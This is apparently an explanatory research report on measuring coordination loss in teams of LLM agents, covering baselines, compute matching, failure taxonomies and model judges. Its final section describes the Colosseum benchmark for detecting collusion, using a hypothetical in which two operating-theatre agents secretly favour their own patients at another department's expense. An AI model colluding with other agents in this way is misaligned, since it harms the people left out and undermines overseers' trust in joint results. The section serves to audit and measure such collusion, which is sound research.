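| Steps of a joint plan | Whether agents divide the work, keep to the order and pass things on in time | Context length and note-keeping in long tasks; errors in the answer format; a single planner that removes the need to communicate |

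## Choosing baselines and calculating the loss from working together

When a job succeeds only if every agent gets its part right, individual mistakes alone can produce a low score. Ten agents that each get their part right 90% of the time, independently of one another, complete the job with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ even if they coordinate perfectly. If this team scored 30%, it would have lost about 65 points to individual mistakes and 5 to poor teamwork. For the team to succeed 90% of the time, each agent would have to be right about 99% of the time.

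The coordination gap is the difference between the team's score and the score the same agents would get if working together didn't reduce their performance. Nobody can observe that ideal score, so designers estimate it from baselines.

### Two estimates of the gap

Suppose two agents extend a booking program. One adds cancellations and the other adds a waiting list, and the job counts as done only if both features work in the combined program. Each agent, building only its own feature, succeeds with probability 0.8. A single agent that builds both features succeeds with probability 0.62, and the team succeeds with probability 0.40.

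Multiplying the individual rates gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is 0.24 higher than the team's score of 0.40. Using the solo baseline of 0.62 instead gives a gap of 0.22.

The product is correct only if the two agents' failures are independent, and they often aren't, because some programs are harder to extend than others. Suppose both agents always succeed on half the programs and succeed 60% of the time on the rest. Each still averages 0.8, but both succeed on the same program 68% of the time. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their successes,

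$$P(\text{both succeed}) = 0.64 + 0.16\rho.$$

With perfect correlation, the expected score is 0.80 and the gap is 0.40. The designer can avoid guessing $\rho$ by having agents build the two features separately for the same set of programs and counting how often both work. This estimate still leaves out the difficulty of making the features work together. For example, a waiting list that passes its own tests may break when a cancellation frees a place.

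The solo baseline includes that difficulty, but it assumes one agent handles two features as well as two agents handle one each. If the longer job fills the agent's context window or uses up its allowance of actions, the solo score drops and the measured gap is too small. The solo comparisons in *CooperBench* and *SILO-BENCH* depend on this assumption.

With 100 runs per condition, the 95% margin of error on the solo estimate is

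$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{100} + \frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{100}} \approx 0.135.$$

The gap could therefore plausibly be anything from 0.085 to 0.355. The team almost certainly loses something, but the runs don't show whether the loss is mild or severe, and the difference of 0.02 between the two estimates is too small to interpret. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 730 runs per condition. Using the same programs in both conditions and comparing the results program by program would take fewer runs. If the team solved only programs that the single agent also solved, 100 programs would give a margin of about 0.08.

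### What each baseline removes

The solo baseline shows that there was a loss, but not which part of working together caused it. Each of the other baselines changes a different part. The last four scores in this table are invented to continue the example.

| Baseline | What it removes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with the whole task and all the information | Messages, divided information and the merging of separate work | 0.62 |
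| One agent with the team's total computation | The same, and any advantage the team had from computing more | 0.70 |
| Two agents without communication | Whatever the messages contribute, good or bad | 0.36 |
| Two agents following a scripted plan | The need to agree on who does what and how the parts connect | 0.55 |
| Two agents with changed partners | Habits that familiar partners share | 0.28 |

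The team's own score is 0.40, so messages seem to add only 0.04. A good script adds 0.15, which suggests that the agents can carry out a plan but struggle to make one. The remaining gap of 0.07 between the scripted team and the solo agent could come from agents departing from the script, mistakes in merging, or the script itself. The drop to 0.28 with new partners suggests that the original pair relied on shared conventions. However, of the effects of messages, the script and new partners, only the script's would exceed its margin of error with 100 runs per condition, and only barely.

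A script must settle the division of work without revealing the solution. For the booking program, it could name the function that releases a place but should not include the function's code. The seating rule that determined which fork each philosopher took first was a script of this kind. A poor script will set the baseline too low and lead the designer to underestimate the gap. The effect of changing partners is easiest to interpret if the new partner is as capable alone as the old one, since a weaker partner would lower the score for reasons unrelated to conventions.

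Each comparison should also change only one thing. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, stress that if two systems differ in both how they coordinate and what information they can access, nobody can attribute a difference in their scores to coordination. The solo baseline breaks this rule because the single agent reads both feature descriptions, while each teammate reads only one. Giving both teammates both descriptions would separate the loss caused by dividing the information from the loss caused by dividing the work.

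Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared five ways of organising agents on 100 prediction-market questions, using the same model, tools and prompt template for each. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, no two arrangements differed significantly. Even when the information is controlled, a comparison needs a large enough sample to detect differences between arrangements.

### Matching the computation

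Teams usually compute more than the single agents they compete with. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many separate answers one agent could give for the price of a debate. If $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, the number is

$$KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r,$$

where $r$ is the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes and doesn't just read. For three agents, two rounds and $r = 0.5$, this is nine answers. Comparing that debate with one answer from one agent would credit teamwork with whatever eight more attempts could have achieved.

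Matching computation exactly is rarely possible, but often unnecessary. If a single agent uses no more computation than the team and scores at least as well, the team has made no net gain from its messages. To show a gain, the team must beat a single agent that used at least as much computation. The solo agent's score of 0.62 for the booking program rules out a gain if that agent used no more computation than the two teammates combined.

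Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applies this rule to a published experiment in which five agents debated. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and the debate's answer 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a majority vote over the five agents' opening answers, written before they read one another's, was right 74.7% of the time. The extra answers therefore added 7.6 points, and the debate then lost 3.1. Across nine published studies, 123 team results beat a single answer, but 53 of them did not beat repeated answers from one model.

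*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that teams designed automatically by software consistently did worse than one model that answered several times and kept its most common answer, even though the teams cost up to ten times as much. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team used two to three times as much computation as a single agent but got the same score, 0.739.

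### The Google and MIT study

Whether a team gains or loses depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Agents in an independent team never communicate, and an aggregator just joins their answers. A centralised team has an orchestrator that assigns and checks work, a decentralised team debates as equals, and a hybrid team combines the two. Kim and Liu (2026), writing under the same title, reported that the original study covered 180 configurations, from nine models, five arrangements and four benchmarks. A later revision added SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, bringing the total to 260 configurations.

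| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | +80.8%, centralised | +57%, independent |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +9.2%, decentralised | −35%, independent |
| Office work (Workbench) | 62.9% | +5.6%, decentralised | −11%, independent |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7%, independent | −19.2%, centralised |
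| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −2.1%, hybrid | −14.9%, independent |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −39.1%, hybrid | −70.0%, independent |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score. In absolute terms, the 81% gain in finance is 28 percentage points and the 70% loss in Minecraft is 40 percentage points, so the loss is larger. The average change over all tasks and teams was −0.3%.

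Crafting an item in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order, and each step changes what the next has to work with. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, but the look-up was instant and every agent could see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do. In finance, agents could study regulatory news, company filings and operations at the same time before the orchestrator combined their findings. The largest gain came from this nearly independent work, so it is weak evidence of coordination.

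#### Predicting when a team helps

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict each configuration's score from the language model's general capability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score, and measures of the team's communication and efficiency. Inefficient teams did particularly badly on tasks with many tools. The best-known result is a rule that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. It comes from two coefficients. If $z$ is the single agent's score, in standard deviations from the average, the estimated effect of more agents is proportional to

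$$0.040 - 0.236z,$$

which reaches zero at $z = 0.17$, or a success rate of about 45%.

The crossing point could be well above or below 45%, because the confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The 260 configurations also come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark tend to be similar. When Kim and colleagues allow for this, the p-value of the 0.236 term rises from 0.004 to 0.105, so the term is no longer statistically significant. They still call the saturation effect their most robust finding, but the term they cite for this shows only that all kinds of systems score higher on tasks that suit a single agent.

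The full model explains about 37% of the variation in scores on configurations held out from the fit and picks the best arrangement for 87% of them. It did worse on three newer models, where it wrongly predicted each time that hybrid teams would be best.

How well the study matched computation is also unclear. Kim and colleagues report equal reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per trial, but the teams took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent. The study's settings allow a single agent 10 iterations and the three workers in a centralised team up to 45 in total. If the teams did use more computation, their losses in Minecraft are more convincing, but part of their gain in finance may have come from that extra computation.

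#### A test with simulated customers

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule on customer service, with another language model playing the customer. Their centralised team scored 28 points below a single agent on average (95% interval 12 to 44). In the two cases where the single agent scored clearly below 45% and the rule predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. With no token limit, the team at best matched the single agent's score, and used 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically did.

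However, the team had a serious flaw in that its orchestrator couldn't see the descriptions of the tools it gave orders about. Only a quarter of its orders to change the database went through exactly as written. The results are good evidence that a low solo score doesn't guarantee a gain for every team, but weaker evidence about teams that share tool descriptions.

Yang and Shi also explain how such a rule can appear by accident. If a single agent gets lucky in a set of runs, its score is too high and the team's apparent gain is too low by the same amount. A plot of gains against solo scores will therefore slope downwards even if the single agent's ability makes no difference. They avoided this by measuring each model's ability on some kinds of customer service and the gain on others.

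### The Stanford study of equal reasoning budgets

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single agents with five kinds of team under the same limit on thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model writes while reasoning, excluding the prompt and final answer. The questions require several facts in a chain, such as finding a film's director, then the director's birthplace, then the river that runs through it. The sequential team is the closest equivalent to a single agent. A planner splits the question into steps, each worker gets an equal share of the token limit and passes its result on, and an aggregator writes the answer.

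These are the average success rates over four models and two sets of questions:

| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

Above 100 tokens, a single agent was usually the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best. At the two largest budgets, it beat the debating team by less than a point, so the result is closer to showing no benefit from teams here than to showing harm.

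Comparing the single agent with the sequential team question by question gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens on the harder question set, only the single agent was right on 124 questions and only the team was right on 72. Both were right on 265 and both were wrong on 714. The single agent leads by 4.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would have given a margin of 3.7 points.

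Tran and Kiela explain the pattern with a theorem from information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single agent can read, and $M$ the messages that teammates write from $C$. Then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any. The theorem describes an ideal reader, though, and a real model may overlook a fact in a long document that a good summary would have put in front of it. It also assumes that one agent could have read everything in $C$, which fails when agents start with separate information.

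#### Where teams did better

The teams' lead at 100 tokens is weak evidence about reasoning, because a limit that small leaves almost no room for it. About half of the sequential team's lead comes from a single combination, Gemini 2.5 Pro on the easier questions. Tran and Kiela could only approximately match the amount of thinking by Gemini, and teams produced more visible thinking under the same limit because they called the model several times.

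The sequential team had an advantage on some heavily damaged text. With Qwen3-30B, the single agent did better when the experimenters hid or replaced 30% of the tokens in its context, but the team did better at 70%. When they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent kept its lead or nearly tied. Splitting the work seems to help when damaged text could mislead one long chain of reasoning. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) similarly suggests that a team gains if its messages remove more distracting text than useful information. This advantage shrinks or reverses for stronger models, which can already find the information they need.

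Some teams also did well with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the harder questions, debate scored 47.0% at the 5,000-token limit, compared with 41.9% for a single agent. But a single agent told to analyse the question before answering scored 45.5%, so much of the difference may reflect how little reasoning the ordinary single agent did. Models could use fewer tokens than the limit allowed. The study also left out tools and images, so it doesn't show whether a team would help with work such as coding.

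### Efficiency, elapsed time and separate access

Equal budgets are a fair way to measure efficiency, since they show whether one agent or several achieve more with the same computation. But people who deploy agents may care more about when the work is finished. Suppose one agent takes an hour to build both booking features, and two agents working side by side take half an hour. The single agent's success rate is 0.62 and the team's is 0.40 per attempt, so the single agent is better at equal computation. In an hour, however, the team can try twice. If a test reliably recognises a working program and the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds with probability $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$. The team then roughly matches the single agent in the same time, using twice the computation. If the program has to be ready in half an hour, the single agent's score after an hour is not a relevant baseline.

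Even "equal computation" can mean several things. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, independent answers, and tool calls. No experiment can match all six at once, and the choice of which to match can decide the outcome, so the designer should make it before seeing the results. In Yang and Shi's pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Matching total tokens would mostly have penalised the team for reading the same prompts several times, so Yang and Shi counted only the tokens that the agents wrote.

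A team may also make use of a budget that a single agent would waste. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes agents that write programs, prove them correct, and share their progress on parts of a proof. Giving one such team more model calls worked better than starting a second, separate copy, up to a budget of about 1,200 calls. For agents that worked in sequence, this was true only up to about 22 calls. A comparison at 20 calls could therefore miss an advantage that appears at 1,000.

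If no agent may see all the data, comparing the team with a single agent on equal budgets doesn't show which system to deploy, because the single agent isn't an option. Suppose cancellations involve payment records that the waiting-list agent has no permission to read. The gap of 0.22 then combines the loss from the restriction with the loss from poor coordination, and better teamwork could recover only the second part. A scripted team under the same restriction is a more realistic target. In the example it scored 0.55, so the agents might gain about 0.15 by planning better.

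## Finding out why a team failed

Baselines show how much a team loses by working together, but not what went wrong in a particular run. Suppose the booking program's waiting list breaks whenever a customer cancels. The agent that wrote the waiting list may not have known how a cancellation frees a place. It may have ignored a message from its partner explaining this. Or it may have understood the message and made a programming mistake. The same test fails in all three cases, so an investigator has to look at what the agents said and did during the run.

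### Labelling transcripts

The usual first step is to read the transcript and label its mistakes. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed a set of labels called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They studied 150 transcripts closely, then published over 1,600 labelled ones from seven systems. MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups, and one transcript can show several of them.

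| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's specification; disobeying one's role; repeating finished steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
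| Verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

Three annotators labelled the same 15 transcripts and reached a kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects their agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of labels on which they agreed and $p_e$ the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. A language model applying the same labels reached 0.77.

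These figures suggest that different readers recognise the same behaviour, although 15 transcripts is a small sample. They don't show that the behaviour made the run fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to successful runs as well. With GPT-OSS-120B, agents wrongly approved faulty output in 94% of failed runs, but also in 50% of successful ones. With Gemini-3-Flash, the shares were 66% and 14%, so the label is much better evidence of failure for Gemini-3-Flash than for GPT-OSS-120B.

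A label can also cover very different problems, and Cemri and colleagues warn that similar behaviour can have different root causes. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) searched transcripts labelled as misalignment for clear cases of one agent failing to account for what another knew or intended. They set aside 258 because the "partner" appeared to be only a program that ran the first agent's code. Of 242 others, 39 contained a clear case. Each case also had to yield a good test question, so there were probably more real coordination failures than they counted.

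Even a clear case can have two explanations. In one of the 39, a coding agent wrote a clock time where a scheduling program expects a whole number for the hour. A testing agent then checked the schedule but not the format. Better communication might have prevented the failure, but so might a coding agent that knew the format. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite MAST as evidence that most failures come from poor coordination rather than the model's limits. Counts of labels can't establish this, because a more capable model might have avoided the same mistakes without any change to the team.

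The labels also reflect the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied, in which agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that three of the modes, including lost conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. Such teams can fail in ways that MAST doesn't cover, such as when no one discovers that an agent has a needed capability.

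### Scoring the steps along the way

Intermediate scores show how far a team got before it failed. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MultiAgentBench*, divide each task into milestones. A language model checks which milestones the team has reached and which agents contributed to each. If there are $N$ agents and $M$ milestones, and agent $j$ contributed to $n_j$ of them, the team's score is

$$\text{KPI} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N} n_j.$$

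A low score can mean that the team divided its work well. If three agents reach all four milestones and every agent contributes to each one, they score 12/12, or 1. If only one agent works on each milestone, they score 4/12, or 0.33.

Zhu and colleagues also have a language model rate the team's communication and planning, and average the two ratings into a coordination score. In Minecraft, where the agents had to build structures together, the three Llama models scored as follows.

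| Model | Coordination score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.4 | 6.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.0 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 9.15 |

The model with the best coordination score built almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues conclude that coordination can't make up for agents that are bad at the work itself. But messages may instead get high ratings merely because they read well. A plan to gather wood, lay a floor and raise the walls looks sensible even if no agent can place a block. The two scores alone can't distinguish these explanations.

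Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Collab-Overcooked*, reduce the role of judgement by comparing the agents' actions with known solutions. Two agents cook in separate parts of a kitchen and pass ingredients over a shared counter, but only one of them knows the recipe. For each agent, the score is

$$\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,D}{m+\beta^2 n},$$

where $m$ is the number of steps in the reference solution, $n$ the number of actions the agent took, and $D$ the number of reference steps it completed in order from the beginning. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty for unnecessary actions. Suppose an agent completes the first 6 of 8 steps but takes 12 actions. With $\beta = 1$, it scores 12/20, or 0.6. If a task has several solutions, the closest match counts, and the team's progress score is the average over both agents.

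Progress scores can distinguish teams that all fail. At the fifth of six difficulty levels, GPT-4o agents completed 2% of tasks and GPT-3.5 agents completed none, but their progress scores were 29% for GPT-4o and 15% for GPT-3.5.

Two further measures help locate the failure. One is the share of necessary requests that an agent makes correctly, and the other is the share that its partner answers correctly. Suppose Bob needs an apple and asks Alice to put one on the counter. If that is the right next step for Alice, the request counts as correct even if she ignores it. A team can therefore score well on requests and still fail because agents don't respond to them correctly. The measures wouldn't show whether Alice misunderstood Bob, forgot the request or couldn't reach the apple.

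Sun and colleagues could write out the solutions by hand because they had only 30 tasks, each with a fixed recipe. The method would be hard to apply to a large software project, where an agent might find a good solution that nobody had listed.

### Tracing a success back through the agents' actions

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from the result, so it doesn't need a reference solution. The benchmark has 100 tasks in an online role-playing game, each for 3 to 20 agents with different skills and equipment. The agents take turns and can coordinate only by chat. The round limits range from 25 to 55 and average 38, although the abstract describes tasks of more than 50 rounds. Gemini 3 Flash did best of the four main models, completing 52.0% of the tasks. None of the four was its developer's most capable model.

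Causal Collaboration Effectiveness (CCE) is the share of all actions that contributed to a success. To calculate it, a model judge (GPT-4.1) builds a graph with an arrow from one action to another wherever the first helped make the second possible.

1. The judge picks out the actions that directly achieved the goal, and these form the first contributing set.
2. It then goes back one round and decides which actions helped to bring about any action already in the set.
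3. It adds those actions and repeats the process until it reaches the first round.
4. A program divides the number of contributing actions by the number of all actions.

Suppose two agents, a woodworker and a wizard, have to make a magic staff. This is a simplified version of one of the benchmark's tasks. The wizard has a bead and needs five sticks. The agents take ten actions.

| Round | Woodworker | Contributes? | Wizard | Contributes? |
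|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cuts two logs | Yes | Writes "I need five sticks" | Yes |
| 2 | Makes eight sticks | Yes | Fights a rat | No |
| 3 | Cuts another log | No | Walks to the woodworker | Yes |
| 4 | Hands over five sticks | Yes | Asks if the sticks are ready | No |
| 5 | Offers more help | No | Makes the staff | Yes |

The judge starts with the staff. It adds the handover in round 4, which supplied the sticks, and then the wizard's walk in round 3, which made the handover possible. It adds the making of the sticks in round 2. In round 1, it adds the logs and the message that told the woodworker what to make. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of contributing actions and $\mathcal{T}$ the set of all actions,

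$$\text{CCE} = \frac{|\mathcal{C}|}{|\mathcal{T}|} = \frac{6}{10} = 0.6.$$

The same calculation gives each agent a score of 3/5, so neither did all the useful work. If the woodworker had scored 5/5 and the wizard 1/5, an investigator would look first at the wizard.

An action can count as contributing without having been necessary, because the judge is instructed to include anything even somewhat helpful. The woodworker, for example, might have made the sticks without the wizard's message. Finding out would require running the task again without it.

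CCE also doesn't help explain failed runs, because they all score 0. If the staff task had ended after round 4, the agents would have taken the same first eight actions and scored 0 instead of 0.6. An investigator could instead trace back from the last milestone the team reached, the handover of the sticks, and look for what was missing.

The zeros also distort the averages. Gemini 3 Flash's average CCE is 0.320 overall but 0.609 in its successful runs. Shu and colleagues conclude from the overall figure that less than a third of its actions contributed to success. That figure is low mainly because the team failed 48% of the tasks, and some of the actions in those runs may have been useful too.

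### Changing one thing and running the team again

The best way to test a suspected cause is to change it and see whether the result changes. An improvement after the change is better evidence of the cause than any number of labels. When Cemri and colleagues changed how a system was set up, success rose by 9.4% in one case and 15.6% in another.

When Shu and colleagues switched off chat in *AgentWorld*, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate fell from 52.0% to 22.9%. Teams that had a shared plan written by people, but no chat, succeeded only 17.6% of the time. Shu and colleagues suggest that silent agents can't repair a plan when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the drop from 22.9% to 17.6% could easily be chance, since it is the difference between 8 of 35 tasks and 6 of 34.

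One agent with everyone's skills and equipment succeeded 28.6% of the time. The apparent advantage for teams may come from taking more actions. Each agent takes one action per round, so a team of ten could take ten times as many actions as the single agent if both had the same round limit.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's comparison of five arrangements avoids such differences by keeping the model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools and prompt template the same. They also set the same length limit for every reply, switched off web search and used only questions about events after the model's training data ended. The arrangements were:

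- independent forecasts that a program averages
- a debate
- a planner with specialists
- a pipeline in which each agent builds on the previous one's work
- agents that revise their forecasts until they nearly agree

They let total computation vary because they consider it part of each arrangement. The pipeline used about 3.6 times as many tokens as the independent forecasters, so any difference between the two could come from the extra computation as well as the coordination.

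They also predicted how each arrangement would fail. For this they used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), which has three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{uncertainty} + \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution}.$$

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities differ from the actual frequencies, and resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. Suppose 100 of 200 events happen. Team A gives every event a 50% chance. Team B is certain that 100 of the events will happen and that the other 100 won't, and it is correct for 75 events in each group.

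| Team | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |

The teams have the same score but need different fixes. Team B can tell likely events from unlikely ones and only needs to be less confident. If it had forecast 75% and 25%, its score would have improved to 0.1875. Team A's forecasts contain no useful information, so adjusting its confidence would not help.

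Three of the five predictions held, but 100 questions were too few to distinguish between the arrangements. The researchers estimated that detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 350 questions per arrangement. The design is sound, but the results are weak evidence about which arrangement causes which failure. Even a larger experiment would show only the average effect of an arrangement, and a run can fail for reasons unrelated to its arrangement.

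### Checking the model judge

Most of these methods rely on a language model to read transcripts, and its mistakes can look like the agents' mistakes. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that looked for false statements but could count a teammate's error against the agent that reported it. Three new judges labelled separately whether an agent had mentioned an error and whether it had asserted the error as true. Their majority label for mentions agreed fairly well with the original judge ($\kappa = 0.71$), but their individual labels for assertions agreed with it much less (0.36 to 0.41), so the original judge had apparently measured mentions. In a test of teamwork, such a judge would penalise agents for reporting one another's mistakes.

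The new judges agreed well with one another, but models can make the same mistakes, so a designer also needs human labels. The rate of agreement with those labels can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports that a judge of simulated users agreed with a human annotator on 77 of 100 transcripts.

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human: pass | 73 | 17 |
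| Human: fail | 6 | 4 |

A judge that passed everything would have agreed on 90. By chance, one would expect agreement on $0.90 \times 0.79 + 0.10 \times 0.21 = 73.2\%$, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.77 - 0.732}{1 - 0.732} \approx 0.14.$$

The judge also missed six of the ten failures. For rare failures, the designer should have people label extra suspicious transcripts, and should publish the full table of agreements and disagreements.

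Shu and colleagues compared their judge with one human annotator on 84 actions, and the two agreed on 82% of them ($\kappa = 0.64$). They also recalculated CCE with two other judges, and the ranking of the four models stayed the same. But a program decides whether a run succeeded, and every failed run scores 0, so the ranking could have stayed the same largely because changing the judge doesn't change the success rates. Dividing each model's average CCE by its success rate gives its approximate CCE in successful runs, the only ones where the judge affects the score.

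| Model | GPT-4.1 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Llama-4 Maverick as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

Each judge ranks a different model first, so Shu and colleagues' finding that Claude Haiku 4.5 wasted the fewest actions when it succeeded depends on the choice of judge.

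*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) provides a better model for such checks. Four experts labelled the transcripts without knowing the model, the run's score or the judge's decision. The judge's agreement with the experts' majority (kappa) ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 across four types of failure. The experts agreed least among themselves (0.40) about invented values in long arguments. When people disagree that much, the designer should first make the written standard clearer. Subject knowledge also matters, and *POIROT* (2026) notes that judging a clinical system may require medical expertise.

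### Diagnosing one failed run

An investigator could combine these methods to find out why the booking program's waiting list broke.

1. Check that the run was valid. The tests may be faulty, or an agent may have given its answer in the wrong format. *MASLab* (2025) found that format errors caused over half of one system's failures on two of three sets of questions.
2. Test each agent's work separately. If the waiting list fails without cancellations, the agent's own mistake is enough to explain the failure. If both features work alone, the problem lies in how they fit together.
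3. Trace the failed test back to the first action that made it fail. Here, the waiting list might look for free places in a table that the cancellation code never updates.
4. Find out what the agent knew when it took that action. Search the transcript for the name of the table that the cancellation code does update. If the partner never mentioned it, the partner withheld information. If the name was in the agent's prompt, the agent overlooked or misunderstood it.
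5. Restore the run to the moment before that action and repeat it, say 20 times unchanged and 20 times with one message that names the right table. If 3 of the unchanged runs succeed and 14 of the others do, the missing information was probably a cause. If 12 of the unchanged runs succeed, the original failure was partly bad luck.
6. Make the same change on other tasks before treating it as a general remedy. A rule that agents must name every table they update may help with booking programs and do nothing for a team whose agents ignore their messages.

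## Measuring collusion against the best joint result

When a team fails through miscoordination, an investigator can often find the mistake that caused it, such as a misread message or a broken promise. Two operating-theatre agents that have agreed to favour each other's patients may make no such mistake, so the investigator needs to know how far the timetable falls short of the best possible one and which department bears the loss. *Colosseum*, which Nakamura and colleagues released in February 2026 and have since revised, measures both by giving agents problems with a known best answer.

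### Problems with a known best answer

Every task in *Colosseum* is a distributed constraint optimisation problem. Several agents each control some choices, each choice has a limited list of options, and exactly one agent controls each choice. The agents share one joint score, which is a sum of local scores:

$$F(x) = \sum_k f_k(x_{(k)}).$$

Here $x$ is the list of everyone's choices, and $x_{(k)}$ contains only the choices that affect local score $k$. In the operating theatre, the choices are the slots the agents book. One local score could count the urgent patients the heart surgeons treat. Another could make the task compound by deducting points when the heart and bone surgeons book the same slot.

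This structure makes collusion measurable because the joint score gives an auditor a fixed standard. The auditor can calculate, without running the models again, what the team would have scored if two agents had chosen differently. Because the agents choose only once, delayed effects can't obscure who caused a loss. In a small problem, a program can find the best score by trying every combination of choices, which nobody could do for a swarm that builds a game.

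*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) had defined collusion for a much wider class of games, where agents act repeatedly and each sees only part of the situation. Nakamura and colleagues chose the simpler setting because in a long game it is hard to separate what a coalition did from what the environment allowed.

### Regret and coalition advantage

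Nakamura and colleagues call a coalition $C$ of two or more agents $\Delta$-collusive if its choices leave the joint score at least $\Delta$ below the best one:

$$F(x^*) - F(\tilde{x}_C, \bar{x}_{-C}) \ge \Delta.$$

Here $x^*$ is the best set of choices, $\tilde{x}_C$ is what the coalition chose, and $\bar{x}_{-C}$ is a baseline for everyone else, such as what they choose when nobody colludes. The auditor sets the threshold $\Delta$, which must be above zero. Since honest agents rarely reach the optimum either, Nakamura and colleagues suggest replacing $x^*$ with the same team's result without collusion.

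The inequality alone is a weak test. Two clumsy agents that double-book every slot satisfy it as easily as two that cheat. *Colosseum* therefore also measures how the loss falls on individual agents. If $r_i$ is the part of the joint score credited to agent $i$, its regret is

$$\delta_i = \max_{x_i} r_i(x_i, \tilde{x}_{-i}) - r_i(\tilde{x}),$$

which is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the outsiders minus the average regret of the members.

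Suppose the heart and bone agents form a coalition against the general surgeons' agent, and each department could earn at most 1 point.

| Agent | Points earned | Best possible | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart (coalition) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Bone (coalition) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General (outsider) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Whole team | 2.3 | 3.0 | 0.7 |

The coalition's average regret is 0.1 and the outsider's is 0.5, so the coalition advantage is 0.4. The overall regret is 3.0 − 2.3 = 0.7. Here it equals the sum of the individual regrets, but the two can differ because the choices that are best for each agent separately may conflict. To compare different problems, Nakamura and colleagues rescale overall regret so that the best score gives 0 and the worst gives 1. If the worst timetable scored 0, the rescaled regret would be 0.7 / 3.0 ≈ 0.23.

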